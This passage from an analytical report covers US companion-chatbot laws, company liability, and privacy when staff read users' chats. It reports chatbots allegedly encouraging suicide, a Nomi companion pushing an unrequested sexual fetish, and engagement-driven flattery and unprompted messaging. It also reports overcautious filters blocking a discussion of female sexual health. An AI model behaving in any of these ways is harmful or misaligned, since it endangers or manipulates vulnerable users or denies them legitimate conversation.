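By September 2026, Tobey and colleagues had counted twelve states with laws on companion chatbots. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect. The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

All twelve require a protocol for detecting when users express suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring them to a crisis service. The protocol is usually a condition of offering the chatbot in the state. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require escalation procedures for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis.

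None of these laws appears to require a person to read or reply to a conversation. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) sets out the wording for three states. Washington allows "automated or human-mediated responses", so a company can choose to automate them. California requires a notice that refers the user to a crisis service, and software can send that notice. Tobey and colleagues compare all twelve laws and mention no duty in the other states to involve a human reader.

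The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) comes closest. Its protocol must use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide what happens when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after getting a crisis line's number. Clinicians may help write the procedure, but the AI companion provides the "additional intervention".

A family's lawyer could still argue that Oregon's wording implies human involvement. Good clinical practice is for a trained person to talk to someone who repeatedly says he wants to die, and a chatbot could arrange that by connecting him to a counsellor. Gluck notes that the law doesn't define the additional intervention, so a court may eventually have to define it.

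The laws also differ in who can enforce them.

| State | Required response to a suicidal user | Who can enforce the law |
|---|---|---|
| California | A notice referring the user to a crisis service | Injured users, who can claim a fixed minimum sum |
| Oregon | A referral, then further intervention by the AI companion | Injured users, who can claim their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
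| Washington | An automated or human-mediated referral | Injured users, under the state's consumer protection law |
| Colorado | A protocol that includes escalation | The attorney general, at $1,000 per violation, in the April 2026 version of the bill |

The Colorado entry is based on a version of the bill that the General Assembly considered before passing the law, so the final terms may differ. In New York, too, the attorney general enforces the law.

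Private lawsuits matter because an attorney general has limited staff and many other cases. Baker Botts' *Oregon SB 1546* (2026), an analysis by a law firm that advises companies, says such lawsuits change a company's calculation from "monitor and respond" to "prevent or pay". However, an Oregon user can sue only if the violation caused them an injury or loss. Someone who never got the crisis number but came to no harm would have trouble suing.

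Connecticut's law deals most directly with design. Tobey and colleagues report that it forbids offering a companion chatbot to minors if the company could reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. A company could therefore break the law even if no child has had such an interaction.

These laws would have changed very little for the divorced woman. Her general assistant might count as a companion in California, where the definition covers systems capable of meeting a user's social needs. It probably would not in Oregon, whose law covers only systems designed to simulate a relationship. Even where a law applied, the chatbot had already complied by referring her to a crisis line, and a single remark would probably not have triggered any escalation.

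### Google's part in the wording

Technology companies have tried to influence these laws while defending themselves in court. In March 2026 Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. All six closely resembled Oregon's law, but with changes that favoured companies.

Every bill except Georgia's exempted chatbots housed within another service, an exemption that could have covered popular products from Google and Meta. The bills also limited lawsuits by victims, and the most restrictive left enforcement entirely to the attorney general. The bills' extra protections for children applied only when a company had fairly definite knowledge of a user's age. Hawaii's bill, for instance, required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty".

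Google publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and one of its representatives suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. Transformer could not find out who had drafted the exemptions, and neither Google nor the sponsors answered its questions about them. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, had not seen any model bill but said Google was consistent about what it wanted. NPR was more definite by September, when it published *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026), whose headline adds that the company was "pushing for loopholes".

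Google had an unusually direct interest in who could sue. It had been a defendant in Garcia's case, and in March a father sued it, alleging that its Gemini chatbot had encouraged his son's suicide (Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026)). Lawmakers have good reasons to consult companies, which know what their software can detect, and Bagchi's complaint that a company can't verify a user's age without invading their privacy is reasonable. But an exemption for chatbots inside larger services has little to do with privacy, and a child can confide in one of these chatbots as easily as in a separate app.

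Some of the exemptions may not have survived. Arizona is not among the twelve states, and according to Tobey and colleagues, Hawaii's final law is the only one without exceptions for business chatbots and other narrow uses.

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* also proposes a federal law, which would require "pause-and-direct" protocols when users raise self-harm and ban gamified rewards. As the name suggests, the chatbot would stop and point the user to help. This is close to what the states already require, and it doesn't require a person to be involved either.

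### A duty of care

On 30 November 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Congress for a broader law. The group's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) proposes a statutory duty of care requiring companies that develop or deploy chatbots to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors. The companies would also have to test their products for children's safety and publish the results.

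The group argues that companies can quietly abandon voluntary commitments, and that they profit from keeping users engaged. It cites leaked documents showing that Meta was training chatbots to message users first, to improve "re-engagement and user retention". It also cites Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, which found in October that ChatGPT for Teens did not reliably recommend a hotline or a professional to teenagers in crisis.

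Conway had already found that Garcia's allegations supported a duty under ordinary negligence law, but a statute would apply in every state and spare each family from arguing the point again. More importantly, its duty to test would apply before anyone was hurt, whereas a negligence claim requires an injury. Published results would also let parents and rival companies compare products, which they can't do with a confidential settlement.

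The words "reasonable" and "foreseeable" would leave much for the courts to decide, and companies would complain, with some justification, that they couldn't tell in advance what would be enough. The Future of Life Institute's *Safe AI for Kids Act* (2026), a model state bill that Garcia has endorsed, partly addresses this problem by requiring independent safety testing. A company that had passed a recognised test could present the result to a judge as evidence.

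Both proposals protect only minors. EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill*, a rival model bill, covers users of all ages, so it is the only one of the three that would help the divorced woman. It also limits what companies can do with chat logs and is meant to work alongside existing law on product liability and negligence.

### Recalls, and the federal agencies

Gaia Bernstein, a law professor at Seton Hall University and a visiting fellow at the Brookings Institution, wants to treat companion chatbots as a public health problem. In the Brookings panel discussion *AI Companion Bots as a Public Health Issue* (2026), she described three layers of harm. The first is missing safeguards, as when a chatbot encourages suicide. The second is addictive features, such as constant flattery. The third is that chatbots may displace human relationships, especially for children still learning how to have them.

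In the long run, she wants regulators to approve these products before sale and monitor them afterwards, as they do with drugs. Because the chatbots are already on the market, she thinks recalls are the urgent need. She argues that the bills people call bans are recalls, because they cover only unsafe chatbots that simulate relationships and a company could bring its product back once it was safe.

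A recall has a major advantage over a lawsuit because a regulator can act on a pattern of harm without proving what caused any single death. Recalls also suit software because a company can withdraw a feature from every phone in a day.

Regulators would find it hard to decide when a recalled chatbot is safe enough to return. A tester can check within a week whether a chatbot still encourages suicide. Finding out whether it stunts children's friendships could take ten years, and a recall that lasted that long would amount to a ban. A sudden withdrawal can also hurt people who are attached to a chatbot, as the closures in China did. Bernstein's approach would be easier to apply if regulators used recalls for the first layer and the most obvious addictive features, and left the third layer to research.

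American federal agencies have so far mostly gathered information. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent company, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The FTC issued the orders under its power to conduct studies, so the companies must answer but do not have to change anything. The answers could still be valuable, because they tell an outside regulator how the companies monitor their chatbots, and the FTC can bring cases based on what it learns.

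In November 2025 an advisory committee of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) discussed chatbots that treat mental illness. It considered hypothetical products, starting with a prescription chatbot for adults with depression, and discussed what a manufacturer should have to prove before selling one and monitor afterwards. The FDA does not have to follow the committee's advice, and its rules probably would not cover a company that offers a virtual girlfriend rather than a treatment, just as they usually do not cover wellness apps.

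### Objections to holding the company responsible

Causation is the hardest thing for a family to prove, partly because people who seek out a companion chatbot are often unhappy already. Sewell had been diagnosed with anxiety and a mood disorder, had just lost his phone, and had access to a gun. A jury would have had to decide whether he would have lived if he had not used Character.AI.

Statistics alone would not settle whether a chatbot caused a particular death. If a chatbot raised its users' risk of suicide by half, there would be 50 more deaths for every 100 that would have happened anyway, so it would have caused one death in three. But a civil claimant usually has to show that the defendant more probably than not caused the harm, and each family could show only a one-in-three chance. On this evidence alone, all 150 families would lose, although the chatbot had caused 50 of the deaths.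 Transcripts can make an individual case much stronger, and Sewell's last exchange was the kind of evidence that might have persuaded a jury. Still, the example is a good argument for a regulator that can act on the overall risk.

Another objection is that these laws could limit users' freedom. Many adults know their companion is software and want it anyway. A company that fears lawsuits may have its chatbot answer any mention of sadness with a hotline number, and the divorced woman would lose the warm reply along with any danger. This is a good reason to write stricter rules for children than for adults. It is a weaker argument against rules on deception, because an adult who has been told that a character is a real person hasn't freely chosen to talk to a machine.

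Lawsuits may also close services that people value. After Conway's ruling, Goldman wrote in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that plaintiffs' lawyers might "overrun and extinguish the AI industry", though he thought it equally possible that such early wins would prove to be false hope. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, but it blamed the high cost of AI entertainment as well as possible liabilities from litigation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Larger companies have faced similar suits and are still in business.

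The last objection is that a company can comply with a protocol without protecting users. California, Oregon and Washington will require companies to publish or report how many crisis referrals they issue in a year. OpenAI says ChatGPT reminded Adam Raine to seek help 100 or more times. Under these rules, those reminders could have added to the total and made the company look diligent. States could easily fix part of this by asking how many users received more than, for example, ten referrals, and what the company did to help those users.

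### Whether an executive should answer personally

Company liability also fails when the company runs out of money. A bankruptcy filing generally pauses lawsuits against the company and leaves the people suing it to share whatever remains with its other creditors. Character Technologies listed more than 200 parties with a possible interest in its bankruptcy case. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that Disney opened the bidding for a licence to the company's technology at $20 million, less than a hundredth of the value of Google's deal two years earlier. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court any sale would have to address "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues", though they only reserved their right to object.

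Holding a named person responsible would avoid some of this, but the state laws don't clearly do so. Oregon's applies to an operator, meaning "a person that controls" an AI companion or makes it available. In law a person can be a company or a human being, so a lawyer could argue that a founder with enough control is also an operator, but a court would more likely take "operator" to mean the company. It is difficult to hold founders personally liable in the ordinary way. Garcia tried to with Shazeer and De Freitas, and she would have had to prove that they had misused the company's legal form.

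Other laws go further and can hold individual managers responsible. Under Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, managers can be prosecuted if, with their consent or through their neglect, their company disobeys certain orders from the regulator about protecting children. The Act was meant mainly for social media and search engines, so it covers only some chatbots. American food and drug law is harsher. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1975, prosecutors have been able to charge an executive who had the authority to prevent a violation, even if the executive did not know about it. If Congress followed Bernstein and regulated companion chatbots like drugs, it could copy that rule.

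It would be reasonable to hold executives responsible for a few things they control, but unfair to punish them whenever a user dies, because some users will die however careful the company is. The law could require a named person to sign a statement before each release describing what tests the company ran, what failures it found, and who would respond to a suicidal user at night. That person would face a personal penalty if the statement were false. American law already requires the chief executives of public companies to certify their financial reports in much the same way.

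The law would have to require the signature of whoever can stop the launch. Otherwise a company might appoint a head of safety with no power to delay a release, who would then be a moral crumple zone, blamed for a decision they didn't control. At Character Technologies in 2023, the signer would probably have been one of the founders, who could still have been called to explain the statement even if the company had gone bankrupt.

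## What companion users say about being read, and reviewers about reading

A company can't promise that someone will respond to suicidal users at night unless software or staff read what those users write. Many users dislike having their messages read, and some may confide in a chatbot only because they think nobody else will see what they say. The divorced woman might never have typed that her children would manage better without her if she had pictured a stranger reading it.

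*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a survey of people who had turned to AI in a mental health crisis, found that 26 per cent did not want to burden another person. Others feared that a person would judge them. A human guardian has to see what users wrote to protect them, but these users were trying to avoid burdening a person or being judged by one.

### Two studies of companion users

For *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion*, Azam, Karim and Das (2026) searched 79 Reddit communities devoted to companion apps for terms such as "privacy", "memory" and "delete account", and collected 2,909 posts from the year to November 2025. They used ChatGPT to help sort the posts, and a researcher checked which ones were relevant. They then grouped the complaints by stage: joining an app, confiding in it, trying to work out what the company does with the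 conversations, and leaving.

Eom, Renner and Chinn interviewed 20 adults from similar Reddit communities in November 2025 for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026). The participants had used companions for four months to five years, on apps such as Replika, Nomi and Kindroid or on general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

Neither study can show how common a view is. The first study's search terms selected people who were already worried about privacy, and the second study mostly missed people who had given up on companions. Neither was designed to measure what users think of human safety reviewers, so those opinions have to be inferred partly from complaints about staff access, filters and age checks.

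### What users accept and what they reject

The more people confide in a companion, the more their chats feel like a diary. One Reddit user compared an app's stored memories to "surveillance in my home when I am talking to my friends". Another asked which developers and support staff could read conversations, and what protected users beyond standard non-disclosure agreements. They also asked what would happen if a user later took a job at the company, where colleagues might be able to open the user's old chats.

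In many posts, users objected to uploading a selfie or an identity document to talk to an imaginary character. Their objection is a problem for anyone who wants companies to involve guardians, because a company can't treat a fifteen-year-old differently, or warn a parent, without some idea of who is using the app.

The people Eom and colleagues interviewed generally wanted some restrictions but not a ban. One supported intervention over suicide or paedophilia, but not guardrails that "basically neuter the personality of the AI". Some supported age limits but disliked some ways of checking age, such as giving a name and birth date to an outside firm. One participant who worked with teenagers expected them to get round any check.

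Participants complained most strongly about how safety measures felt. A paying ChatGPT user said that the tone changed and a blue badge appeared when the safety system took over, which made them feel "stigmatized just for having a feeling". Another user set off filters by discussing female sexual health. One participant preferred the fixed banners in Google's Gemini, which give legal and medical warnings without changing how the chatbot talks. This suggests that some users would tolerate a crisis intervention if the companion kept its usual voice and explained plainly what was happening, though the evidence comes from only a few people.

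Stigma also makes it riskier to involve relatives. One participant posted a screenshot of a conversation with a companion and deleted it within two hours because of harassment. This participant had also received death and rape threats. A therapist who used a companion said members of a support group had called them "double-crazy". A warning from an app that sells virtual girlfriends would reveal much more about the user to a relative than a warning from ChatGPT, which is a very common product.

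*The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 354 American adults who used chatbots for emotional support at least monthly. Those who liked the idea of an extra login step often wanted it to keep out people who could pick up their phone, such as a "snoopy spouse". These users may find it more acceptable to be read by a reviewer who will never meet them than by a family member.

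### What happened when users reported harm

One of the 20 interviewees used a companion on Nomi to work through emotions, and it began introducing a sexual fetish that the user had never asked for. The user contacted support, tried fixes from Reddit and gave up after two or three weeks. The user said that when people raised such problems on forums, the lead developer told them they must have prompted the behaviour themselves. The user also said the company deleted negative posts and blocked people who asked questions in good faith.

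Other users gave similar accounts. One left Nomi because its developers became confrontational with people who reported problems. A Replika moderator sent another a "wall of legalese" and suggested the user had probably tried to trick the chatbot into breaking its rules. The ChatGPT user who objected to the blue badge had filed a disability rights complaint against OpenAI and heard nothing for more than a month.

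These accounts are one-sided, since Eom and colleagues deliberately took participants at their word and the companies might describe the same exchanges differently. But the complaints weaken the case for trusting these companies with more access. The users had asked for a person's attention and sent the evidence themselves, so privacy did not prevent the companies from reviewing it. If a company handles such reports badly, users have little reason to believe that it reads their other messages for their own good.

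### Whether people hold back when someone may be reading

Experiments give some reason to think people are more open with a computer than with a person. *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* (Grohol, 2026) describes research by Lucas and colleagues in which people concealed less from a computer agent than from a human interviewer and reported more symptoms of depression and trauma. In an experiment Lucas's team published in 2014, all participants talked to the same animated interviewer on a screen. The researchers told some of them that it was automated and others that a person was operating it. Those who believed it was automated were less afraid to disclose things, and observers rated them as more willing to do so.

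That is fairly good evidence that people are more guarded when they believe a human is listening. But a reviewer would only read the conversation later, and probably never will, so the possibility of review could have a much smaller effect.

Kwesi and colleagues asked people to imagine a chatbot with various privacy controls, such as a way to delete conversations. About a third of the participants, 116 people, said such controls would let them be more honest. Slightly more, 121, doubted the controls would work as promised, and 40 said both. One participant worried that being too honest about mental health could lead to "the police showing up at your house". These were predictions about an imaginary product, and the survey did not test human review.

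People's behaviour looks less cautious. In a survey of 300 American ChatGPT users by Tran, Lu and colleagues, 82 per cent rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, yet nearly half had discussed their health with one. *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) found that almost all its interviewees shared more when a chatbot seemed empathic, and that most did nothing to protect their privacy. Several companion users in Eom and colleagues' study, including one who said that the "genie is out of the bottle", had given up on privacy.

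The evidence that monitoring drives people to other services is weaker. Some Reddit users said they would leave, or had left, over identity checks or changes to privacy policies. Others recommended running a model on one's own computer, where neither a company nor a guardian can see the conversation. Two of Eom and colleagues' 20 interviewees did this, but they were unusually technical. Of the people Kwesi and colleagues asked about local processing, only 4 per cent had used it for emotional conversations. It also increased people's willingness to use a chatbot less than any other control did. Many did not understand local processing, or assumed it would make the chatbot less capable.

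So users seem unlikely to leave en masse for now. But those who do leave could be the ones a guardian most needs to reach. The Tumbler Ridge shooter, for example, reportedly said she would switch to another AI tool.

How much this matters depends on how many people stay silent. Suppose that 1,000 users would write about suicide if they thought nobody could read it, and that human review would get useful help to 200 of them. If 10 per cent of users stay silent because they know about the review, it still helps 180, while 100 people lose a conversation that may have done them some good, which seems worth it. If half stay silent, the review helps 100 people and 500 say nothing, which is much harder to defend. A company could better estimate how many would stay silent by recruiting volunteers, telling some of them that staff may read their chats, and comparing what the groups disclose.

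It could avoid the problem by keeping the review secret, but that would be deceptive, and the secret would probably come out.

### Confidentiality with a therapist and with a reviewer

A therapist also hears things that her patient would tell nobody else, and she sometimes has to act on them. Patients still confide in therapists, partly because they know who is listening and what the limits of confidentiality are. A therapist normally explains these limits at the start, for example that she may tell others if the patient is in serious danger or a child is being abused. If she gossips about a patient, the patient can report her to a licensing board. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the US Supreme Court also protected what patients tell their therapists from use as evidence in federal courts, reasoning that therapy depends on trust.

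A chatbot user doesn't know whether a reviewer is reading the conversation, or who the reviewer is. The reviewer's duty of secrecy usually comes from a contract with the company or a staffing agency. If she breaks it, the company can dismiss her, but the user may never find out and couldn't name her in a complaint. The conversation also lacks the protection that a therapist's notes have. For instance, a judge has ordered the release of most of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats.

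The difference is greatest when a company refers someone to the police. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) examined the referral policies of major American AI companies and found that none stated any limit on how the authorities could later use a conversation. By contrast, federal law limits the use of addiction treatment records to prosecute patients. Borrowing from that law, the paper proposes that a judge review the case before the state punishes a user for the conversation itself. Prosecutors could still use the conversation as evidence of other crimes under the ordinary rules.

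This looks like a sensible compromise, because the company could still warn the police about a threat and the user would have some protection against punishment for words alone. It would be less helpful to someone who fears the police visit itself.

When a user and a reviewer are anonymous to each other, the user doesn't have to face the reviewer afterwards the way a patient has to face her therapist, and the reviewer can't think less of her if they happen to meet. This advantage depends on the reviewer being unable to tell who the user is.

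### The people paid to read

People read chats mainly to improve the chatbot or to look for danger. Much of the recent reporting is about those working to improve the chatbot, who have access to intimate material but can do little to help anyone.

Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts and sometimes whole conversations. A contractor reads the prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and rates several possible replies. The work is partly meant to make ChatGPT flatter people less and stop describing itself as human. Some of the users whose prompts the contractors read had asked ChatGPT not to share what they wrote.

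The contractors do not see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of what ChatGPT has stored about the user, which may include where the person lives. If a contractor reviewed the divorced woman's conversation, the summary might mention her divorce, her children, her town and the job she was applying for. A neighbour might recognise her from these details, though a stranger in another country could do little with them.

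Cox also saw instructions telling contractors to escalate tasks with possible safety concerns. Escalation would help the woman only if someone at OpenAI could trace the task to her account, and did so soon enough. The reviewers' ratings could still make replies safer for later users, but that doesn't mean the reviewers are looking after her.

Contractors for Meta seem to have seen more. *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025) summarised *Business Insider*'s interviews with four of them, who said they had seen real names, phone numbers, email addresses, selfies and explicit photographs. They also said that unredacted personal data was more common on Meta's projects than on similar work for other companies. Some users were talking to the chatbot as if to a romantic partner. According to Entrepreneur's *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’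 Personal Data, Including Selfies*, one worker found personal data in more than half of the chats, and Meta had supplied some of it.

Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of staff who search millions of ChatGPT messages for danger and can't keep up with the disturbing ones. A woman it calls Sarah used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living. When a team like that reads their messages, users lose some privacy and may still not get help in time.

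Pay and distress are best documented in an older case. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) describes workers who labelled violent and sexual text so that OpenAI could make ChatGPT less toxic. Much of the text seems to have come from the internet, not from users' chats. Four workers told Perrigo that the job had scarred them mentally and that counselling sessions were rare and unhelpful because of pressure to be productive. Their employer, Sama, replied that staff could see licensed therapists individually or in groups.

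Reading intimate chats could be easier than that work, because most conversations are not horrifying. It could also be harder, because the reviewer knows the person is real and may never learn what happened to them. A company that makes someone responsible for suicidal users should at least give her time to recover, a colleague to consult and, where possible, news of what happened to the user.

Pressure on reviewers can also make their reviews worse. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) reported that agencies managing more than 10,000 contractors were checking whether they used AI to take shortcuts, and that several people who reviewed ChatGPT prompts had lost their jobs. If a reviewer pastes a private conversation into another chatbot, a second company may receive it, and the first company loses some of the human judgement it paid for.

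### How the companies replied

OpenAI told Cox that it runs conversations through its Privacy Filter, a model that detects and removes personal information, before contractors see them. The company acknowledges that the filter can miss unusual identifiers and ambiguous private references. Meta said it had strict policies on access to personal data and limited what contractors saw, but that contractors on personalisation projects could see certain personal information.

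Companies differ in how openly they tell users that people might read their chats. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Gemini displays a line saying that humans review some saved chats. Anthropic said it removes account identifiers before humans review chats from users who have switched on the relevant setting. OpenAI did not answer when Cox asked where it told users this, and pointed to a help page only after the story came out.

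Constantin argues that removing names does not excuse a company from its duty to inform people. The European Union's highest court ruled in September 2025 that this duty applies when the company collects people's data, whether or not the eventual recipient could identify them.

### Ways to reduce exposure, and their cost to the reviewer

Most of the obvious protections also take away something a safety reviewer might need.

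| Measure | What it protects | What the reviewer may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Removing names and places | The user's identity | Who threatened whom, and where the user is |
| Showing only the flagged passage | The rest of the conversation | Signs that a remark is a joke, fiction or part of a long decline |
| Allowing only a few trained staff to read | Privacy from a large workforce | Speed, and colleagues who know the user's language |
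| Letting users delete chats permanently | Past confessions | Evidence of risk building up over weeks |
| Logging every access | Protection against snooping | A little time, and perhaps the willingness to open earlier chats |
| Telling users that people may read | Their ability to choose | Frank messages from people who now hold back |

Removing names causes the fewest problems when the reviewer only has to decide whether to warn a contact. She doesn't need the woman's name or her sister's, because software can address the message. If she has to send an ambulance, a second employee could unlock the address and record the reason, which would take a few minutes and require another person on duty. Names should also be replaced with consistent labels, such as "sister" or "person A", so that the reviewer can still follow a quarrel.

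OpenAI has released its Privacy Filter for anyone to use, so smaller companion apps could adopt it too. But software that removes the name of a bridge or a medicine because it looks like a private detail could hide the most important fact in the conversation. Companies should test redaction on simulated crises and measure how often it changes a reviewer's decision.

Users can also do some of the redacting. In an experiment with 188 people, *Disclose with Care* (2026) let some participants revise the transcript of a chatbot interview on a sensitive topic. Those who edited with an AI's help disclosed less identifying information, and their answers remained as useful to the researchers. This would suit the reviewers who rate replies, because their work can wait until users have finished editing, but not a safety review, because a suicidal user could delete the signs of risk.

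The conflict over deletion is the hardest to resolve. Deletion was the most popular kind of control in Kwesi and colleagues' survey, but a user who deletes the conversation after every bad night leaves the reviewer with only the latest one. That conversation may look harmless on its own, just as OpenAI's software allegedly classified Adam Raine's last photograph as harmless. A company could keep a short note about past danger after deleting the conversation, but it would have to say so beside the delete button, because some users doubt that deletion works and an undisclosed note would prove them right.

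The timing of the notice also matters. Azam and colleagues point out that people agree to the terms when they join, but often share their most sensitive thoughts much later, once they have become attached. They recommend reminders as the relationship develops. The first time a conversation turned personal, a companion could tell the user that staff may read it if the user seems to be in danger. People could then decide for themselves how much to share, though some would say less.

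An access log is a small burden on the reviewer, provided somebody checks it and she doesn't get into trouble for opening an earlier conversation with good reason. The company could also show users the entries about their own accounts, with the date, the reason and the reviewer's job title instead of her name. Users would then know that someone had read their conversation, and could ask the company to justify it. In an emergency, the company could delay showing the entries for a few days.
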